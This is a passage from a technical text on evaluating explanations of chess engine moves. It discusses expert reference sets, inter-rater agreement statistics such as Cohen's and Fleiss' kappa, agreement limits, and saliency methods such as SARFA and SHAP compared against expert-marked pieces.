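A comment may contradict the engine because the annotator made a mistake, in which case the reference is better without it, or because the annotator was judging something different. Suppose a grandmaster praises a pawn sacrifice that lowers White's win chance by 15 percentage points according to the engine. Black can defend, but only by finding four difficult moves in a row with little time left. The grandmaster may be right that the sacrifice was the best practical choice, but a filter that removes comments contradicting the engine would still remove this one.

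Hebbar and colleagues are aware of such cases. They label a move an inaccuracy if it costs between 10 and 20 percentage points of win chance, and they note that human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about these moves, "often for sound practical reasons". They therefore exclude inaccuracies when they test whether commentary distinguishes good moves from bad ones. Their full benchmark of 325 positions has 60 inaccuracies, but only one is among the 125 positions with gold atoms. The reference therefore contains almost none of the moves on which people and engines most often disagree, whether because of the filter or the choice of games.

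Filtering out expert reasons that Stockfish's search refutes makes sense if the question is why Stockfish chose a move, because an explanation shouldn't lose marks for omitting them. The filter makes less sense if the explanation is supposed to help a person choose a move against another person. Using the filtered reference as evidence that experts agree with engines would be circular, since the researchers removed the disagreements.

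The paper doesn't report how large a contradiction has to be for the filter to remove a comment, or how many comments it removed. With both figures, readers could tell how much human judgment is missing. Researchers could also keep the contradictory comments in a separate list, with the engine's score beside each, and run the evaluation with and without them.

### Checking the set for gaps

An explanation gets no credit for a good reason that isn't in the reference, so whoever builds the reference needs to know how much is missing. Hebbar and colleagues tested this on 25 positions. For each position, two annotators judged whether the gold atoms covered the most important observations about the move fully, partially or not at all, and they could add missing points. One annotator judged the atoms fully complete for 92% of positions and the other for 88%. They judged the rest partially complete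 and typically added a single point.

These percentages correspond to 23 and 22 of the 25 positions, so between three and five positions had a gap according to at least one annotator. The sample is small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 25 is wide, from about 75% to 98%.

The annotators were also much weaker than the players whose analysis they were checking, if that analysis is grandmaster-level. Their Lichess blitz ratings were between 1800 and 2200, while the median grandmaster's is 2730. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2200 could expect about 5% of the points against the median grandmaster. Such a player can notice that an obvious threat is missing, but is less likely to notice the absence of an idea that only a grandmaster would have seen.

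The design of the check probably raised the figures further. The annotators read the gold atoms before judging them, and accepting a sensible list is easier than thinking of what it omits. In the ending won by Ke5, for example, an annotator who has just read about the opposition may not think of the key squares. In a stricter check, a second expert would write down the reasons for the move before reading the gold atoms, then compare the two lists.

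## Measuring how much experts disagree

Suppose a second expert writes down the reasons for Ng5 before reading the gold atoms, and the two lists differ. Whether the reference needs fixing depends on what the experts disagree about.

### Facts, importance and wording

Two experts may disagree about a fact. For example, one writes that White comes out of the line with d5 a pawn ahead, and the other writes that Black can always win the pawn back. An engine search will usually show which of them is right.

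Two experts may agree on the facts but disagree about which idea matters most. One starts with the double attack on f7. The other starts with the time White uses by moving the knight again while most of White's pieces are still on their starting squares. Both points are true. A deeper search can give a better estimate of who stands better, but it can't show which point a comment should make. Telling experts in advance which alternative to compare with the played move narrows the choice, but experts answering the same question can still rank true reasons differently.

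Two experts may also make the same point in different words. "The knight attacks f7" and "White threatens to fork the queen and the rook" describe the same threat, because a knight that captures on f7 attacks both pieces. The longer version suits a beginner and the shorter one a club player. Whoever compares the two experts' lists has to decide whether these statements count as agreement.

Raters who agree about a position can also appear to disagree about the facts because they interpret a word differently. For example, one rater may mark the claim "Black must play d5" false, taking "must" to mean that Black has no other legal moves, while another marks it true, taking "must" to mean that the other moves are worse.

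Chess players share an intuition about what a "bad bishop" is, but even experts find the term difficult to define. Traditionally, a bishop is bad if its own pawns stand on squares of its colour and restrict it, especially if those pawns are in the centre. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that learned to identify bad bishops from expert judgments. Two of the paper's authors, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE master, judged the black bishop in 200 middlegame positions and called 78 of them bad. The program learned rules from half of the positions, using features from the chess engine Crafty. On the other half, the rules matched the experts' labels 72% of the time, while always answering "not bad" would have matched 61%.

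The program then selected the bishop that its rules misclassified most badly, and the experts explained their label. They said the bishop was not bad, since the pawns hardly restricted its movement. The program next showed them a bishop that was also mobile but that they had labelled bad. The experts compared the two positions and added a second criterion, the number of pawns on the bishop's colour and how central they were. After eight rounds of such questions and five new features, the rules matched 95% of the labels.

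So the experts had used criteria they hadn't stated, and questions about specific positions revealed most of them. Two players who disagree about a bishop may likewise be weighing mobility and pawns differently without knowing it. The method has limits, though. The experts judged that one bishop wasn't bad, since it could join the queen in an attack on White's king, but Možina and colleagues found it practically impossible to turn that reason into features.

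### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label alike:

raw agreement = items labelled alike / all items

Raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that was left to achieve:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement on each label is the share of items one rater gives that label multiplied by the share the other rater gives it. The total chance agreement is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

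Suppose two raters check 100 claims and each calls 90 of them wrong. If they assigned these labels at random, they would both say "wrong" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and both say "right" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 82 claims, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If each rater had instead called half of the claims wrong, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 82% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64.

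This is the prevalence problem. A low kappa can mean that the raters are guessing, but it can also mean that nearly all the items belong under one label. Imagine two raters who each judge 90% of claims correctly, whatever the claim, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of claims in any sample, but their kappa depends on the mix:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
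|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 70% | 82% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |

The raters are equally good in all three rows. A study should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and how often the raters used each label.

High raw agreement can be just as misleading. In the completeness check on 25 sets of gold atoms, one annotator found 23 sets complete and the other found 22. These counts don't show whether the annotators noticed the same omissions. If they found gaps in entirely different sets, they agree on 20 sets (80%) and kappa is −0.11. If the second annotator's three incomplete sets include the first's two, they agree on 24 sets (96%) and kappa is 0.78.

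Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. For a single item, it starts with the share of pairs of raters who agree. If there are n raters and n_j of them choose label j, that share is

item agreement = Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (n (n − 1))

If three of four raters label an item "wrong" and one labels it "right", agreement on that item is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. The average agreement over all items replaces raw agreement in the kappa formula. Chance agreement is Σ p_j², where p_j is the share of all labels in the study that are label j.

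The prevalence problem also affects Fleiss' kappa. Suppose four raters check ten claims. All four call seven of the claims wrong, three of the four call another two wrong, and they split evenly on the last. The average agreement per claim is 0.83, but 90% of the labels are "wrong", so chance agreement is 0.82. Fleiss' kappa is therefore only 0.07, although the raters are unanimous on seven of the ten claims.

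### What three chess studies measured

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, had players rate comments on chess moves. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, players checked single claims, and the masters who worked with Press and Golubev chose between two explanations. Their figures for agreement look alike at first sight:

| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
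|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five players rated above 1500 in rapid games on Chess.com (average 1776) | Rate 250 comments, five for each of 50 moves | Fleiss' kappa: correctness 0.54, relevance 0.24, completeness 0.24, fluency 0.23, clarity 0.18 |
| *Hallucinations on the Board* | Four players rated 1800–2200 in blitz on Lichess | Decide whether each of 50 claims is correct | 73–91% for pairs of players; Cohen's kappa 0.11–0.70; Fleiss' kappa 0.285 |
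| Press and Golubev | Fifteen titled players, none a grandmaster | Choose the better of two explanations (232 choices) | 63% for two masters on the same question; kappa about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50% |

A kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is commonly called "moderate" agreement, and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Among the kappas for a whole group of raters, only the one for correctness in the study by Kim and colleagues reaches "moderate", although the two players who agreed most in *Hallucinations on the Board* reached "substantial". The three studies' designs differ too much to rank the kappas directly.

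Kim and colleagues conclude that experts disagree less about correctness than about qualities such as relevance. That is plausible, and *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, reports a similar pattern. When 12 of the 107 discussions were independently relabelled, chance-corrected agreement was lower for a label the paper describes as partly subjective than for the other two.

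The size of the gap is less certain. Players rated correctness on a three-point scale and everything else on a five-point scale, and a coarser scale leaves less room for small differences. The kappas also compare how each player's scores rank the five comments on a move, and ordinary Fleiss' kappa counts a disagreement between first and second place as much as one between first and fifth. If one player ranks the comments A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E, they agree on one place out of five. Chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is 0, even though the two orders are nearly the same and have a rank correlation of 0.8.

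Judging whether a comment is fluent takes no chess knowledge, yet agreement on fluency was about as low as on relevance and completeness. Much of the low agreement therefore probably comes from the scale and the statistic, rather than from chess players disagreeing deeply about what matters in a position.

The prevalence problem affects the figures from *Hallucinations on the Board*. Hebbar and colleagues chose the sample so that their language-model judge had rejected 70% of the claims. The players could answer "correct", "mostly correct", "incorrect" or "cannot determine", and the analysis counts "mostly correct" as incorrect, which puts even more claims under that label. If the average pair of players agreed 80% of the time, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.285 implies a chance agreement of 72%, which is what one would expect if the players called about 83% of the claims incorrect.

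Merging the labels also means that a player who says "mostly correct" now agrees with one who says "incorrect" and disagrees with one who says "correct", even though the difference from "correct" may be a quibble about wording. Missing analysis alone can't explain the remaining disagreement, because the players could see the engine's analysis while they worked.

Unlike the other two groups, the masters chose which of two explanations better accounted for one side's advantage. Both explanations could be true, so much of the masters' disagreement is about which reason matters more. Their kappa is no higher than the other groups', although they were the strongest raters. This doesn't show that playing strength has no effect on agreement, because no study gave the same task to weaker and stronger players. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since five club players may all accept a flawed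 plan if none of them sees the refutation.

Raters agree more when they only have to report what is in a text. For *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024), two people labelled sentences from chess textbooks as positive, negative or neutral about a move, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. The paper reports this as "65%", which a reader could mistake for raw agreement. About 60% of the labels were positive, 21% negative and 18% neutral. At those rates, chance agreement is 44%, so a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to raw agreement of about 81%.

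### The agreement limit

When experts disagree, even a perfect metric can't match all of them. The agreement limit is the highest score it can be expected to reach, and for correlations it follows from a simple model. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, each score the same set of comments, and that every score is the sum of two parts:

score = shared judgement + personal error

The errors are independent of each other and of the shared judgement, and they are equally large for both annotators. Write V for the variance of the shared judgement across comments and E for the variance of the errors. Only the shared part makes the annotators' scores move together, so the correlation between them is

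r = V / (V + E)

Now replace annotator B with a metric that reproduces the shared judgement exactly. Its scores contain no error, so its correlation with annotator A is

V / √(V × (V + E)) = √(V / (V + E)) = √r

This is the limit. It is higher than r because only one side of the comparison is noisy.

Two of the players in Hebbar and colleagues' study marked which gold atoms each of 25 comments covered. Their coverage shares correlate at 0.835, so a perfect measure of coverage would correlate at √0.835 ≈ 0.91 with a single player's shares. The language-model judge that automates this marking reached 0.73 with one player and 0.75 with the other, while a judge as good as a third player would reach about 0.835. Dividing the judge's average of 0.74 by 0.91 gives 0.81, an estimate of its correlation with the players' shared judgement.

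Averaging the scores of several annotators cancels some of their errors and raises the limit. For k annotators, the limit is √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)), which is 0.95 for these two.

With only 25 positions, these numbers are all rough. The standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.49 to 0.88. The interval around 0.835 runs from 0.66 to 0.92, which puts the limit anywhere from 0.81 to 0.96. A direct test of the difference would be somewhat more precise, since the players and the judge scored the same comments. Still, the judge could be nearly as good as a third player or much worse. With 300 positions, the interval around 0.74 would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.79.

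The model also makes assumptions that may not hold. It counts everything the annotators have in common as shared judgement, including shared mistakes. If both players overlook the same paraphrase of an atom, a metric is penalised for recognising it. A metric trained on these two players' labels could learn their habits and even exceed the limit. The players may also not be equally reliable. They could add missing points to the gold atoms before marking coverage, so some of their shares may be based on different lists, which would lower r.

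Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. On average, one player marked 41% of the atoms as covered, the other 47%, and the judge 33%. A metric that always gave exactly half of a player's score would correlate perfectly with that player but be useless as an estimate of coverage.

The largest gap in the example is that both players worked from almost the same list of atoms. They judged whether a comment mentioned each point, which mostly takes careful reading, and hardly had to judge whether the list contained the right points. If two experts each wrote their own list and scored the comments against it, their scores would probably correlate less, and the limit would be lower.

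Choices between two explanations need a different calculation. If each master has the same probability q of picking the explanation most masters prefer on every question, two masters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Press and Golubev measured 63% agreement, which implies a q of about 0.755. A metric that always picked the generally preferred explanation would therefore match an individual master about 76% of the time.

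The limit is lower if some questions are clearer than others. In the extreme case, all masters agree on 26% of the questions and toss a coin on the rest. Two masters still agree on 26% + 37% = 63% of the questions, but a perfect metric also matches a single master only 63% of the time. The true limit is between 63% and 76%. In the study, masters preferred the explanation with the higher generalization score, the metric under test, in 60.8% of their choices. That looks respectable when the limit is in this range rather than 100%, but the confidence interval, from 49.8% to 71.5%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

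The kappas from Kim and colleagues can't be used in either calculation. The correlation formula works only if a study reports how the raters' scores correlate with one another.

### Ways of handling disagreement

If the raters disagree about wording, the easiest remedy is to improve the instructions and try again. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023) did this with sentences that describe and evaluate moves. In a first round on 10% of the data, two annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement. This round exposed problems in the guidelines, and after these were corrected, agreement in a second round on 30% of the data rose to the level conventionally called "almost perfect". Outside games, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 among three experts who rated explanations, and attributes this agreement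 to a one-hour workshop in which they discussed the criteria and some sample entries.

Training raters can hide real differences of opinion. If instructors teach all the raters to count a threat as more important than a gain of space, the raters will agree more often, but partly because they were taught the same rule. Researchers should publish the training guidelines with their results so that readers can see which questions the researchers settled in advance.

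Guidelines won't resolve disagreement among experts about why Ke5 wins the ending. Suppose three of five experts explain the move by the opposition and two by the key squares. A majority vote would keep only the opposition, so an explanation based on the key squares would score zero even though it is correct.

Voting works better on facts. If each of three players judges a claim correctly 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time, or 94% with five players. But players who have learned the same rule of thumb will make the same mistakes, so extra votes from them add little. The result of a vote also doesn't show how close it was, or whether the strongest player was in the minority. With four players, there can be ties. If an engine can check the claim, using the engine is better than voting.

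Using several reference lists avoids the problem with the key squares. The researchers keep each expert's list separate, compare an explanation with each one, and count only the best match. Explanations based on the opposition and on the key squares can then both get full marks. But scores rise with the number of lists. If a vague explanation has a 40% chance of matching any one list, and the lists are independent, it has a 78% chance of matching at least one of three. Scores from a study with three lists per position are therefore not comparable with those from a study with one.

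Merging the experts' lists into one long list has the opposite effect, because an explanation that mentions only the opposition now covers just half of the reference, although it is no worse than before. Hebbar and colleagues take the atoms for each position from one expert source and acknowledge that a comment on a different but sound line gets no credit.

Researchers can also keep every label, report each expert's results separately and never decide who is right. This suits questions of taste, such as whether a puzzle is fun. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence from expert players' ratings that the puzzles its system recommends may be slightly more fun. Separate figures for each player would show whether most players enjoyed the puzzles a little more or a few enjoyed them a lot more.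 But keeping every label also means recording mistakes as opinions, such as when a player miscounts the defenders of f7. And if one method of explanation does better with five of the experts and worse with three, somebody still has to decide whose view counts.

Finally, a study can restrict the evaluation to items on which the experts agree, as Press and Golubev do in part of their analysis. Over all 232 choices, the masters preferred explanations from the new method, BinProp, 59.9% of the time. This rose to 66.9% on questions where at least 75% of them agreed, and to 74.6% on unanimous questions. The increase does not necessarily mean that BinProp's advantage is clearest where the experts are most certain.

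A rise like the one from 59.9% to 74.6% can come from selecting the unanimous questions alone. Suppose that all questions are equally clear and that each master has a 60% chance of preferring BinProp on any given question. With three masters per question, all three prefer BinProp on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions and all three reject it on 0.4³ = 6.4%. BinProp therefore wins 77% of the unanimous questions, even though no master is surer about them. In the real study, two masters agreed 63% of the time, more than the 52% expected under these assumptions, so some questions probably were clearer, but the rise is not evidence of that.

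The filter also discards most of the data. Only 71 of the 232 choices belong to unanimous questions, and the 95% interval for BinProp's share widens from 48.5–70.9% to 48.4–94.7%. The filter removes the positions on which the masters disagreed, and these may be where a good explanation is most needed.

In one test of their judge, Hebbar and colleagues use only the 29 of 50 claims that all four players had marked incorrect with high confidence. These claims are about as certain to be wrong as human ratings can establish, so they are a fair test of how many errors the judge misses. But the set contains no correct claims, so a judge that rejected everything would score perfectly.

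## Comparing highlighted pieces with experts' marks

Saliency maps are the easiest explanations to compare with expert analysis because experts can give their analysis in the same form. The expert marks the pieces that matter for a move, the method gives every piece a score, and a program checks whether the marked pieces have the higher scores. Unlike comparing written comments, this doesn't require splitting text into claims or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

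### Removing a piece and asking the engine again

To score a piece, a program uses the engine to evaluate every legal move, removes the piece, evaluates the moves again and compares the two sets of values. It then puts the piece back and repeats this with the next one. This requires only the engine's outputs, so it works for Stockfish as well as for a neural network. The methods differ in how they turn the two sets of values into one score.

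*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a position in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. From there the bishop attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7, while White's knight on a4 protects it. A good saliency map should highlight the knight, but not White's queen on d1 or Black's pawn on c6, which have nothing to do with this tactic.

Two methods from 2018 wrongly highlight the queen. Greydanus and colleagues, who worked on Atari video games, measure half the squared change in the value of the whole position, though another version of their method compares the probabilities of all the moves. Iyer and colleagues measure the drop in the value of the chosen move. Both methods give the queen a high score because White is much worse off without it, whatever the move.

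### The SARFA formula

Puri and colleagues propose SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). A piece scores high if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move more than that of the other moves (specificity) and leaves the relative values of those other moves mostly unchanged (relevance).

Write Q(m) for the value of move m. The first step converts the values into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

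share of the chosen move = e^Q(chosen) / Σ e^Q(m)

The sum covers the moves legal both with and without the piece. Δp is the drop in this share when the piece is removed. If removing the queen lowers the value of every move by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The second step leaves out the chosen move and computes shares for the remaining moves in the same way. Call these R(m) before the removal and R′(m) after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much they have changed:

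D = Σ R′(m) × ln(R′(m) / R(m))

D is 0 if the shares are unchanged, and it has no fixed upper limit. SARFA converts it into a similarity K between 0 and 1, and then takes the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either of its inputs is low. Suppose removing a piece lowers the chosen move's share by 0.4. With a divergence of 0.25, K is 0.8 and the score is 0.64 / 1.2 = 0.53. With a divergence of 4, K is 0.2 and the score is 0.16 / 0.6 = 0.27.

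To compare the methods on the bishop move, suppose White has only three moves, with these invented values in pawns: Bb6 (+2), the pawn move h3 (+1) and Bb4 (−2). The position's value is the value of its best move.

| Piece removed | Change in the move values | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's knight on a4 | Bb6 falls from +2 to −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.76 |
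| White's queen on d1 | Every move falls by 9 | 40.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Black's pawn on c6 | Bb4 rises from −2 to +3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |

Only SARFA ranks the knight first, but it still gives the pawn about half the knight's score. Without the divergence (K = 1), the pawn would get 0.65, so the relevance step lowers an irrelevant piece's score but doesn't bring it to zero.

The scores also depend on the unit of Q, which the formulas don't specify. If values are in pawns, a difference of a tenth of a pawn multiplies a move's share by e^0.1, or about 1.1. If they are in centipawns, the same difference multiplies it by e^10, or about 22,000, so the best move's share is close to 1. Anyone who repeats the method should report the unit.

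### What three experts marked

To build a reference set, Puri and colleagues took 100 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move. A piece counts as important if at least two of them marked it.

An expert either marks a piece or doesn't, while a saliency method gives each piece a numerical score. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve compares the two by trying every threshold above which a piece could count as highlighted, so no single threshold has to be chosen. Suppose a position has five pieces. The two that the experts marked score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three unmarked ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

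| Highlight pieces that score at least | Marked pieces highlighted | Unmarked pieces highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The curve plots the second column against the third. Its height is 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or 0.83.

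Counting pairs gives the same number. Two marked and three unmarked pieces form six pairs of one marked and one unmarked piece, and the marked piece has the higher score in five of them. In the sixth, the marked piece scores 0.4 and the unmarked piece 0.6. A perfect map has an area of 1, and random scores give an area of 0.5 on average.

SARFA's area was 0.92. Puri and colleagues plot its curve alongside those of the two older methods and conclude that SARFA is better than both at finding the pieces the experts marked. They also tried Δp and K separately, and combined them using the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. The harmonic mean did best, but they tested these variants on the same 100 puzzles they used to compare the methods, so its advantage may be smaller on new puzzles.

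They also tested whether irrelevant changes to the board affect the maps. In each position, they removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked. In a separate run, they removed a random piece that SARFA had rated unimportant. The area was 0.92 both times.

These results are for Stockfish 10, which scored positions with a heuristic formula. Today's Stockfish uses a neural network, so the same figure may not hold for it. For Go, Puri and colleagues show a map of one position for the program MiniGo. The map highlights a group of four white stones and the black stones that might help capture them. This looks sensible, but no Go experts marked any positions to compare with the map.

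### How good is an area of 0.92?

In one of the paper's examples, White sacrifices the queen on h7. Black's king has to take it, and a rook then gives mate on h5 because White's bishop guards the escape square g6. SARFA highlights both the rook and the bishop. But a map could miss the bishop and still have an area of 0.925. With four marked and 20 unmarked pieces there are 80 pairs, and 74 of them are in the right order if the other three marked pieces come first and the bishop comes below six unmarked ones. A viewer of that map would probably not understand the mate.

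The area also depends on which squares are included. Adding 59 empty squares with a score of 0 to the five-piece example would raise the area from 0.83 to 0.99 without improving the map. The paper describes scores for the pieces on squares, which suggests that it left out empty squares, but a study should state this explicitly. It should also state how it treats the piece that moves. Removing that piece makes the chosen move illegal, so SARFA's formula can't score the piece, yet the map of the queen sacrifice highlights the queen. If the program automatically gives the moving piece a high score and the experts routinely mark it, the area rises even though this agreement is no evidence of insight.

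The majority vote also discards disagreement. If only one of the three experts marks a black pawn that blocks an escape square, the pawn counts as unimportant, just like a pawn nobody marked, and a method that highlights it loses credit.

Puri and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed, so the agreement limit is unknown. Researchers could estimate how well a person does by scoring each expert against another. If one expert marks three of the four pieces that another marked, and one of the 20 that the other left unmarked, the area is (0.75 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.85. A score of 0.92 would be excellent if the experts agreed about this much, but less impressive if they nearly always marked the same pieces. Publishing each expert's marks would settle this, and is as easy as publishing the vote.

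### Methods since SARFA

Fritz and Furnkranz (2021), in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps*, proposed changes to adapt these maps to chess. Perturbation means altering part of an input, here by removing a piece. The catalogue record of their conference paper has no mention of a test against experts, so it is unclear whether they ran one.

*PVCFA* (Molinari, 2023) follows the pieces along a whole line of moves, whereas SARFA considers only the current move. The code repository (user name mrcMlnr) contains maps for the puzzles that SARFA used and a claim that they carry more information than SARFA's, but no score against the expert marks. The extra information could lower that score if it highlights pieces that the experts left unmarked.

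A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the saliency scores. The adapted version moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can score a king. The abstract reports performance "on par" with the state of the art on 102 puzzles but doesn't specify whether experts supplied the standard for comparison.

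SARFA scores each piece separately, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge may make its maps incorrect. As with the checkmate masks, it can miss both pieces when two guard the same escape square. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in combination instead. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the pieces, and the result is White's win chance, which the Lichess formula calculates from the engine's evaluation.

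His first example has White's rooks on e4 and e3 against Black's queen on c6, with an even chance for each side. Start with only the two kings, which is a draw (50%), and add the three other pieces one at a time. There are six possible orders, and the value of the e4 rook is its average effect over all of them:

| When the e4 rook arrives | Number of orders | White's win chance before and after | Effect |
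|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 50% → 98.3% | +48.3 |
| After the other rook only | 1 | 98.0% → 99.7% | +1.7 |
| After the queen only | 1 | 1.7% → 27.7% | +26.0 |
| Last | 2 | 28.3% → 50% | +21.7 |

The average is 28 percentage points. The other rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56, so the three values add up to zero and the position stays at 50%. A one-piece method only removes the e4 rook from the full board, so it would give that rook just the last figure, 21.7.

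The values that Spinnato's method assigns to pieces always add up to the engine's evaluation, which makes them easy to read. In a 2016 game between Melkumyan and Gabuzyan, White's bishop is stuck behind its own pawns. The method assigns 40 points to Black's knight and 27 to the bishop, and a player would also consider the knight the better piece.

But this explains why the position is good or bad, while SARFA explains why the engine chose a move. A rook can be worth a lot and have nothing to do with the best move. To evaluate the method against expert marks, researchers would therefore have to ask the experts a new question, such as how much each piece contributes to White's chances. Spinnato has not done such an evaluation. He supports the method with examples he selected himself and acknowledges that he has no controlled study with human learners.

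The computation required also rises quickly with the number of pieces. With 14 pieces besides the kings there are 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, which he considers about the practical maximum. With all 30 there are about a billion. His program samples at most 10,000 combinations and gives the engine a tenth of a second for each, so the values for a full board are rough estimates.

### Boards that could not occur

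SARFA and SHAP cannot score kings, because no chess engine can evaluate a board without a king. In a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, the best move is a quiet king move to g1, but a SHAP map of the position gives the king no value. In a checkmate puzzle, an expert may well mark the king that White is attacking, and neither method can match that mark.

Pins cause a similar problem. Suppose it is White's move and a black knight stands between White's bishop and Black's king. Removing the knight would leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules don't allow. Puri and colleagues skip every removal that creates an illegal position, so the knight gets no score, even though the pin may be the reason for White's move.

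When a board is illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, the program records it as a draw. These rules let the calculation continue, but the first has the engine evaluate the board with a different side to move, and the second adds a score that no engine produced.

Legal boards can also be misleading. In another of Spinnato's examples, White has about a 3% chance of winning, and the map shows White's own f4 pawn as helping Black. This is because White would give mate without the pawn on several of the boards with pieces missing. Those boards need not be reachable from the actual game. He warns that the values are averages over hypothetical boards and do not show what would happen if the piece disappeared. A coach who told a student that the f4 pawn was to blame for the position could be quite wrong.

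### Empty squares, later moves and quiet positions

An open file or an empty escape square can be the reason for a move, but there is no piece on it to remove. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also adding pieces. Later moves are also a problem. In the puzzle with the knight move to g6, the Leela network stored important information about h4, where White's rook gives mate two plies later. A map made by removing pieces can highlight the rook, but it can't show where the rook is going or why, and it can't highlight h4 unless a piece already stands there.

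Experts who may mark only pieces have the same restriction as the map, so the comparison doesn't penalise the map for it. A map and an expert can agree perfectly on the rook and the bishop while someone viewing the map misses the mate. This is one reason to evaluate statements instead, as later work has done, because a sentence can name an empty square or a move that hasn't happened yet. Press and Golubev explain moves by motifs, and *Hallucinations on the Board* compares written claims with expert analysis.

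The choice of puzzles also limits the result. When only one move works, its share is high, and removing a piece that the tactic needs makes that share fall sharply. In a quiet position, 20 moves may be almost equally good, each with a share of about 5%, so Δp can't exceed about 0.05 and SARFA's score about 0.10. If a program rescales such scores to run from 0 to 1, as Puri and colleagues do before drawing the curves, tiny fluctuations in the engine's evaluation can make pieces look important.

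The experts' task is also harder in quiet positions. In a puzzle, they can work out the solution and mark the pieces in it. When asked why an engine prefers one developing move to another, different experts may mark quite different pieces. A reference for ordinary play would need quiet positions and probably more than three experts. The web page for the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) announced plans to expand the set, but even many more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't show which pieces experts mark in quiet positions.

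### Did the engine rely on the highlighted pieces?

These methods change the board and measure the engine's response, so they provide some evidence about the engine itself. If the value of Bb6 drops sharply without the knight, the engine's preference depends on the knight in that sense. Agreement with experts adds little to this evidence, because in a puzzle with one solution, any strong engine will rate the move lower when a piece the solution needs is removed. Two engines with very different internal computations could therefore produce nearly the same map and the same area.

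SARFA also identifies only pieces that support a move. In the position with the mate on h7, removing White's g2 pawn made the Leela network much more likely to play the mate. The drop in share is negative, so the formula can't give the pawn a meaningful positive score. An expert would also leave the pawn unmarked.

Some researchers test saliency maps without experts. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, trained a neural network to play Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a pawn to the far row. He compared several methods by removing pieces and letting the program play on against itself. These are the results from positions that the network judged to be even, where the player to move normally won 51% of the games:

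| Method | Games won after removing its top-ranked piece | Games won after removing its bottom-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (one piece at a time) | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% |

Occlusion found the piece whose loss did the most damage, which is roughly what it measures. But it put useful pieces at the bottom of its ranking. Four plies before the end of a game, it was the worst at identifying the pawn that was about to win, while LIME and Shapley value sampling were the best. So the ranking of methods depends on the test, even when the test doesn't involve human opinion. Breakthrough is much simpler than chess, and Pálsson studied explanations of evaluations, so the result doesn't show that SHAP would beat SARFA on the expert-marked puzzles.

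An easier check is to scramble part of the network and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what that part had learned. *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* found that changing the network's output layer, which produces the values of the moves, barely affected a popular method's maps. For a chess network, researchers could compare the maps with the experts' marks before and after scrambling. If the area stayed near 0.92, the agreement would come from the method or the puzzles, not from anything the network had learned about chess.

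## Scoring commentary by similarity and by language-model judges

A program can compare two sets of highlighted pieces more directly than two written comments. The oldest method of scoring a comment is to count the words it shares with an expert's, and a newer one is to have a language model read and score it.

### Counting shared words

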